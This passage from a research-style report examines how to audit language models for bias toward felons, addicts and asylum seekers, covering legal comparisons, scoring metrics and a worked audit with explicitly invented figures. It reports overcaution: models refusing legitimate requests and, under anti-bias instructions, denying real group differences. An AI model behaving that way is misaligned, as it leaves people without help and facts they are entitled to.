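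The replication also poses a difficulty for the argument. With the experiment's other factors set aside, the type of stigma accounted for at least 35 per cent of the variation in each reaction, and whether the person could have controlled the cause accounted for at least 3 per cent. These are minimum figures, so the comparison is rough. But if the difference is as large as it looks, people respond mostly to the kind of label and much less to a particular person's responsibility for it.

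Participants also saw behavioural stigmas as more reversible than physical ones, which conflicts with text that portrays felons and addicts as unable to change.

Attribution research describes whom people blame, and people can be wrong about who deserves blame. Critics of the conduct argument answer it differently for each of the three labels.

Addiction is a disorder, and failed attempts to stop are among its symptoms. A person may be responsible for first taking a drug without being equally responsible for still taking it ten years later. Although a disorder doesn't excuse stealing from a relative, the word "addict" doesn't imply that anyone stole.

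Convictions are far more common among African American men than among men in general, which Shannon and colleagues attribute partly to discrimination within the justice system. Two people may have done the same thing, but only the one whom the police stopped and a court convicted is a felon. The label is therefore an unreliable guide to conduct, though the two are usually related.

Seeking asylum is a right under Article 14 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The label "asylum seeker" refers to something a person does, but that conduct is not wrong, so the argument does not justify negative text about asylum seekers.

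Even when someone has acted wrongly, criticism should fit the act. A conviction for tax fraud justifies saying that a man cheated on his taxes, but not that he is violent, and the word "felon" doesn't specify the offence. The conduct argument can therefore explain why a fair model might have a somewhat higher rate of negative completions for felons than for Mexicans, but it justifies few negative claims beyond those the label entails.

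### When a model should distinguish between groups

Wang and colleagues argue that good models must treat groups differently on some questions but not on others. They separate tests of fact from tests of value, in which the designer must state which values a good answer reflects. They put sentence completions such as "The woman worked as" in a third category, tests of association. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be, so no completion is clearly right. Wang and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding what to investigate, but too vague to show whether a model draws the right distinctions.

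One set of eight tests has 2,000 multiple-choice questions per test. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. The questions in one test are about which of two religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum in the United States because of persecution in a given country. A model that defaults to "neither" as the impartial answer will be wrong if only one group faces persecution.

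Two scores summarise the results:

DiffAware = correct distinctions / all questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions between groups that the model should treat alike)

Suppose a model draws the right distinction in 600 of the 1,000 questions that need one, and wrongly favours one group in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its DiffAware score is 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600 / 800, or 0.75. GPT-4o and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did best of the ten models in the study on two established fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new tests.

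The tests don't cover criminal records or addiction, but for those labels, too, the question is whether the label matters to the task. A felony conviction can affect whether an American may serve on a jury. A past addiction can affect which painkiller a doctor should prescribe, and a pending asylum claim can affect whether someone may take a job. A template such as "The felon worked as" sets no such task, so it doesn't justify a completion that dwells on faults.

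### Legal protection

Discrimination law mainly regulates decisions about jobs, housing and services, so a hostile completion about an invented felon would not normally break it. The law is still a useful comparison because legislators and courts have reached different answers on how far to protect people whose status results partly from their conduct.

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 can protect people with a drug addiction, but not when an employer acts because of their current illegal drug use. Someone who has completed treatment and no longer uses drugs may be protected. In Great Britain, regulations under the Equality Act 2010 do not count addiction to alcohol, nicotine or any other substance as a disability, unless it began with medically prescribed drugs or treatment. An illness that results from addiction, such as liver disease, can still count. If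 a hospital rejected a nurse because she had once been addicted to street heroin, she might therefore have a claim in the United States, but the addiction itself would not give her one in Britain.

US federal employment discrimination law doesn't list criminal records among protected characteristics. It can still restrict their use, because a rule that excludes everyone with a record may shut out a larger share of Black applicants without a good business reason. In 2012, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces this law, issued guidance on the use of such records. On 28 October 2026, it voted to rescind that guidance with immediate effect. The decision doesn't restore the policies that the guidance had replaced or require employers to give up lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance.

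The change removes only the agency's guidance. Employers still have to consider federal, state and local hiring laws, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026), a briefing from an association for human resources staff. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency is also close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines meant to help employers avoid unintended discrimination, and has sent the proposal to the White House for review.

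Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a more open list of protected grounds. It forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on grounds such as sex, race, religion or "other status". In *Bah v United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that immigration status can count as "other status", but gave states more freedom to justify differences in treatment based on it because it involves an element of choice. The Court thus accepted the conduct argument as a reason to weaken protection, but not to remove it.

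In an earlier case, *Thlimmenos v Greece* (2000), Greece had refused to appoint a man as a chartered accountant because he had a criminal record for refusing, as a Jehovah's Witness, to wear a military uniform. The Court ruled that a state can also discriminate by treating people alike when their situations differ significantly. Greece should have distinguished his offence from those that suggest dishonesty. The judgment depended on his religion, so it does not protect everyone with a record, but a completion that treats all felons as thieves makes the same mistake the Court condemned.

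### Insult, self-stigma and worse decisions

Negative text can harm the people it describes in at least three ways. It can insult them if they read it, lead them to believe the stereotype about themselves, and influence others who make decisions about them. Most of the evidence concerns stigma in general, not text from language models.

Insults from people in authority can stay with someone for years. Hulsey, Zawislak and colleagues (2023), in *Stigmatizing imagery for substance use disorders*, interviewed 14 people in recovery, 12 of whom had also been involved with the criminal justice system. One woman described waking from an overdose to hear the ambulance crew mocking her and calling her disgusting. Contemptuous text from a chatbot might hurt less, because the reader knows no person wrote it, or it might hurt in much the same way. The interviews can't settle this because they were about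 pictures and personal experience.

Accurate content can also cause harm. Research participants reported that photographs of syringes and of people taking drugs made them want to use again. A detailed description of an injection might have the same effect on some readers. A completion could therefore harm a person in recovery even if it contains no stereotype or contempt, and the harm would depend on the reader.

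Self-stigma occurs when people apply a stereotype to themselves. Someone who comes to believe that addicts never recover may see no point in treatment. Hulsey and colleagues cite research that links stigma to delayed treatment, higher dropout and less willingness to seek help. In a US survey they cite, 22.7 per cent of people who needed treatment said stigma had kept them from seeking it. These findings show that stigma can do serious harm, but they don't show how much a model's text adds to the stigma people already meet at work, at home and in hospital.

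There is evidence about each step by which a negative completion could lead to worse decisions about people, but little about the whole process. Hulsey and colleagues describe an experiment in which written descriptions that called someone an "opioid addict" or emphasised an unkempt appearance made that person seem more dangerous and made readers want more distance from them. Wording can also affect language models, nine of which recommended less intensive care after reading stigmatising medical notes. But we lack a study that follows a model's text about a felon, an addict or an asylum seeker to an actual decision by an employer, landlord or official.

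### Refusal, pity and erasure

Refusing is the simplest way for a model to prevent these harms, but it can cause others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested how evenly models refuse harmful requests about different groups. They made 800 templates from requests in an existing dataset, such as one for a text arguing that a group doesn't deserve healthcare, and inserted the names of 41 groups. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 refused most often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or Muslim, and less often when the target was American, Canadian or male.

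The models should have refused all these requests, so each case where they complied was a failure. The study included no label for crime, addiction or asylum. If developers concentrate on legally protected groups, models may be more willing to write abuse about felons than about Mexicans.

Refusing a legitimate request can also do harm. A woman who wants help explaining an old conviction in a job application gets no help from a model that avoids the subject, and the refusal may suggest to her that her past is unmentionable. A completion audit might record the refusal as harmless because it contains nothing negative.

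The same measures can miss pity. Pity is kinder than anger, and Weiner's research links it to a willingness to help, but it can also be condescending. If a model described every asylum seeker as a traumatised victim waiting for rescue, a regard classifier might not flag the completions, even though they would leave out people's ambitions, skills and ordinary feelings such as boredom.

Positive completions can stereotype people just as narrowly as negative ones. Kotek and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for jobs that would suit various people, and annotators found a stereotype related to diversity in 40.4 per cent of the answers about Black people, compared with 13.9 per cent when the prompt didn't mention race. The suggestions for a white man included manager, lawyer and chef, while many of those for a Black trans woman were jobs such as diversity consultant or LGBTQ+ youth counsellor. These are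 respectable jobs, but the answers imply that her identity is her main qualification. A model could stereotype the three groups in this report in the same way by suggesting that every felon become a mentor to young offenders, every addict a recovery counsellor and every asylum seeker an interpreter.

Too much caution can also make a model leave out facts people need. Wang and colleagues gave three large models four different instructions to avoid bias, and in nearly every case the models became worse at identifying real differences. Some correct answers became wrong. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, after the instruction, that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions made models more likely to answer that one group had a claim, where they had previously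 answered that neither did.

Avoiding negative completions could also mislead people with stigmatised labels. Someone with a felony conviction may ask which professions are closed to them. If the model politely answers that "everyone has the same opportunities", they could spend a year training for a job they can't get. A patient with a past opioid addiction needs their doctor to take it into account before prescribing painkillers.

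Newer models still lean towards equal treatment, but they may be able to recognise more relevant differences between groups than their answers show. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, on Wang and colleagues' four tests of values. They had each model decide whether the situation justified treating the groups differently before it answered the question. This method produced the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule.

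A high DiffAware score doesn't show that a model is fair, because the score excludes questions in which groups deserve the same treatment. A model that treated every difference between groups as relevant could still score well. The researchers also found that correcting a model's initial judgement about whether a difference mattered did not always improve its final answers and sometimes made them worse.

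## How should an evaluation that includes these labels be designed?

An auditor should define what counts as bad treatment before choosing labels, because the right comparison, task and raters depend on that definition. Many bias tests have skipped this step.

### Defining what the test measures

In 2020, Blodgett and colleagues reviewed how language technology researchers used the word "bias". *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the review found the word applied to concerns as different as stereotyping and the unfair distribution of jobs, and that papers often described these concerns only briefly or vaguely.

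Blodgett and colleagues examined StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping with sentences written by crowd workers. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) explains that both tests defined stereotypes so loosely that the workers had to rely on their own understanding, and they could disagree about whether a true generalisation counts. One worker might consider "Many asylum claims fail" a stereotype and another a plain fact, so a total score that mixes their judgements has no clear meaning.

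*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found widespread gaps in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

Wallach and colleagues recommend a method from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured contested ideas such as democracy. The method separates the broad idea, its explicit definition, the instruments used to measure it and the resulting measurements. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, an auditor would choose the groups and list observable patterns, such as comparing people to animals or diseases, before writing instructions for raters or training a classifier.

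The Meta audit was meant to measure bias, but its working definition counted restating a conviction as bias, just as it counted an insult. People with convictions could have pointed this out if shown the definition, even if they knew nothing about classifiers. Wallach and colleagues give a similar example, where members of the groups concerned notice that a list of demeaning patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

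### Whether to include these labels

There is a reasonable case for leaving out "felon" and "addict". Both words imply something discreditable, so a high rate of negative completions is hard to interpret. Testing them alongside ethnic groups may suggest that a conviction deserves the same protection as ancestry, a view many people reject. The two labels also tend to rank at the top, which can draw attention away from groups whose high rates can't be explained by the meaning of the label.

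By contrast, Smith and colleagues argue that ignoring a group is a form of exclusion, because it in effect treats the group as not worth measuring. Leaving out a label also removes the evidence of harm, and a developer who never sees a result for people with convictions has little reason to look for a problem.

The second case is stronger, because an auditor can answer most of the objections by changing the scoring. If the auditor scores restated convictions separately from insults, a high rate of insults is easy to interpret. The objections hardly apply to "asylum seeker", which implies no fault.

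### Who chooses the list

Existing lists of groups reflect the priorities of the people who made them. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) tested 171 groups in categories that follow Google's list of protected groups. Criminals and homeless people come under "lifestyle" with goths, nerds and celebrities, and immigrants under "political" with communists and Trump supporters. An average across the "lifestyle" groups would reveal little about criminals, and the heading implies that people choose to be homeless.

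Smith and colleagues consulted experts on racial justice, disability language and several ethnic and LGBTQ+ communities. In their published list, they mark the terms that community experts reviewed, but they mark none on the characteristics axis. So the paper gives no indication that people with convictions, addictions or asylum claims reviewed the words for their own groups. An auditor could ask people in these groups which words they encounter, who uses them and in what situations.

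An auditor can rank "felon" and "Catholic" together by how often completions express contempt, because neither word entails contempt. Rates of negative regard are not comparable in this way, because "felon" already implies a crime. For accusations of crime, it is better to compare "a felon" with "a person convicted of tax fraud" than with "a Catholic".

### Choosing a comparison

A negative rate means little without a comparison, and each comparison answers a different question.

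| Comparison for "asylum seeker" | What a gap indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| average of all groups | worse treatment than the rest of the list | depends on who is on the list |
| a nonce word, such as "blicket" | an effect beyond that of an unfamiliar word | the model has hardly seen the word |
| the same person without a label | the full effect of mentioning the status | includes entailed content |
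| the same status in other words | the effect of wording | can't detect bias that both wordings share |

The Meta audit used the first comparison. Suppose ten groups have an average negative rate of 15 per cent, and one of them has a rate of 20 per cent. If the auditor adds ten more groups with rates of 40 per cent, the average rises to 27.5 per cent and that group goes from above average to below it, although the model's text about the group hasn't changed.

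Nonce words avoid this problem, but Smith and colleagues found that GPT-2 assigned sentences containing them much lower probabilities than sentences with real descriptors. A classifier for offensive dialogue also gave many nonce words middling scores, which may reflect uncertainty. A familiar word with little stigma may be a better baseline. Smith and colleagues used "left-handed" to replace descriptors they wanted to hide from their style classifier.

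The best first comparison for "asylum seeker" is a person with no label, but a difference in the completions could come from hostility to foreigners in general. A second comparison with another kind of migrant, such as someone applying for a work visa, can separate that from hostility to asylum seekers in particular.

### Completions, advice, stories or real tasks

Lum and colleagues use the term "trick tests" for tests that try to provoke bias in contrived situations. They compared three such tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. One trick test measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is".

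The researchers tested seven models, including three sizes of Llama 2. The middle size was the least biased of the three on every trick test. On the realistic tasks, each scored in three ways, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while picking a size at random would give three on average. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a fair result for bedtime stories doesn't guarantee one for user profiles. The study covered only gender and used models that are now old, but it shows why an auditor can't assume that completions predict behaviour elsewhere.

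A larger and newer study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), also found that results depend heavily on the design of the test. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked them. For bias, rankings for gender and race within one benchmark were more alike than rankings for gender in two different benchmarks, so a model's rank depended more on the kind of test than on the group it concerned.

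Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a multiple-choice test on which leading models are nearly perfect, correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The answer isn't in the text, so a model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may reason badly. A near-perfect BBQ score is therefore weak evidence about how a model writes about asylum seekers. The researchers caution that weak agreement between bias tests doesn't prove that the tests are faulty, because bias may be several things.

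Sentence completion is still useful for evaluating base models, and Leidinger and Rogers argue that it also matters for chat models as they merge with search engines, where people type fragments. They used 12 openings, such as "Why are" followed by a group. Toxic stereotypes increased greatly when they removed the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat.

Chat models may also refuse to complete such prompts, and the counting method can change the measured refusal rate. When Llama 2 had a safety instruction, a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" classified 99 per cent of its replies as refusals. A language model that judged the replies by meaning classified 51 per cent as refusals. An auditor should report refusals separately and check a sample by hand.

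Advice tests come closer to decisions about people, and stories can reveal stereotypes that no single text would show. The best test for a company about to use a model is the task the company will use it for. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate language model systems for their work. All of them had rejected public tests that didn't fit their needs, and many had built their own. One described the difficulty of getting a number and having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Some gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they suggest that a housing company would learn more from testing a model on letters to tenants than from a general score for "asylum seeker".

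### Involving and protecting people

People with convictions, addictions or asylum claims can help define the harm, write prompts and rate the results. Wallach and colleagues warn that members of a group may feel excluded if researchers ask for their views only after settling the definition of harm. For *SDARE-Bench*, three psychologists and an anthropologist helped refine prompts, design measures and rate replies. Such experts can recognise stigma, but they may not know which remarks asylum seekers hear from landlords.

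Participation also carries risks that differ between the groups:

- An asylum seeker may fear that something they say will reach the officials deciding their claim.
- Someone with a conviction may not want an employer to learn about it from a list of contributors.
- For someone in recovery, detailed descriptions of drug use can bring back cravings.

Auditors should collect as little personal information as possible, let people contribute anonymously, and let raters skip any text without losing pay. They should pay participants for consultation as well as rating. Where the law restricts work by asylum seekers, auditors need legal advice before offering payment, so that taking part doesn't endanger anyone's asylum claim.

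Raters from outside these groups need protection too, because reading hundreds of insults is unpleasant. Wallach and colleagues list unfair pay, exposure to distressing text and burnout from long training among the possible consequences of a measurement project. Esiobu and colleagues note that people with visual or other disabilities may find an online rating platform hard to use, which can skew the results.

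### Publishing the results

A table that lists "a felon" as the "most marginalized group" can mislead readers. Some will take it as a finding about society, and others will assume that the model insulted felons. People with convictions may see another public ranking that puts them at the bottom. The table would be clearer if it reported how many completions contained an insult and how many only mentioned a crime.

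Developers may also respond to a bad score by blocking the label. Wallach and colleagues point out that suppressing demeaning text can remove text that people want, such as help writing about their own lives. A refugee's account of being called a parasite contains the insult without endorsing it.

Readers need some offensive examples to judge whether the raters were right. A few of each kind are enough, and the auditor should choose them at random within each kind so that readers don't take the worst outputs as typical. *SDARE-Bench* includes a content warning and guidance against reproducing harmful material unnecessarily. It also warns against using its results to rank models as safe.

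If an auditor publishes every prompt, developers may train their models on them. Half of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed were uncomfortable with public datasets for this reason. An auditor can instead publish the definition, the scoring guide and some of the prompts, and show the rest to outside researchers who agree not to release them.

### A worked example for "asylum seeker"

Suppose that an auditor wants to know whether a model adds accusations or insults to text about asylum seekers more often than to text about other migrants. The test uses five phrases:

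- "the asylum seeker";
- "the person who has applied for asylum", which expresses the same status in other words;
- "the person who has applied for a work visa", which describes another migrant;
- "the person who has applied for a parking permit", which describes an applicant of no particular origin;
- "the person", which has no label.

The auditor works with people who have claimed asylum to write 40 templates, ten each about work, reputation, home life and neighbours. No template mentions crime or misfortune. The model completes each template ten times for each of the five phrases, which gives 400 completions per phrase and 2,000 in all.

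Three raters, at least one of whom has claimed asylum, read each completion. They assign it to the most serious of the four kinds of negative completion it contains, or mark it as a refusal or as none of these. Raters count an unsupported accusation against the invented person as a false stereotype, and comparing the phrases then shows whether such accusations are unusually common for asylum seekers. The 6,000 judgements take 50 hours at 30 seconds each.

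Raters need a short fact sheet, because they can't tell a true generalisation from a false one without knowing how many claims fail. They should also judge truth and harm separately. Le Jeune and colleagues asked their panel both whether an association reinforces a harmful stereotype and whether it is frequent in real data, since a real pattern can still do harm through constant repetition.

Some raters also see copies with the label masked, to check whether raters are reacting to the label. The auditor reports how often raters agree, and whether those who have claimed asylum judge differently from the others. A majority vote could hide such a difference, because the two raters without that experience can outvote the one who has it.

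The table shows invented results, as percentages of the 400 completions for each phrase. Completions of none of these kinds make up the rest.

| Phrase | Entailed content | Needless generalisation | False stereotype or accusation | Contempt | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| asylum seeker | 30 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| applied for asylum | 34 | 4 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| applied for a work visa | 22 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
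| applied for a parking permit | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| no label | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Accusations, stereotypes and contempt together make up 12 per cent of completions for "the asylum seeker" and 5 per cent for the work visa applicant. The gap is 7 percentage points, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(2 × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 400) ≈ 0.054

The 2 is an assumed allowance for similarity between completions of the same template. In a real audit, the auditor would estimate it by resampling whole templates. The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from 1.6 to 12.4 points, so the model probably treats asylum seekers worse than other migrants, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The gap between the two wordings for asylum is 3 points, with an interval from −3 to 9, so the test can't show whether the wording matters.

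The sample is also too small to enforce a strict limit on contempt. To show that fewer than one completion in 1,000 contains contempt, an auditor would need about 3,000 completions without a single case.

The auditor then repeats the test with a realistic task, such as writing a notice that introduces a new tenant to the neighbours. The auditor uses the same five descriptions and scoring guide but keeps the results separate, because a model may do well on one task and badly on the other.

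The published result would give the gap and its interval for each task, along with the refusal rates, but no ranking. It would also break the figures down by topic. If most of the accusations came from the ten templates about neighbours, the developers would know to examine that kind of text first.
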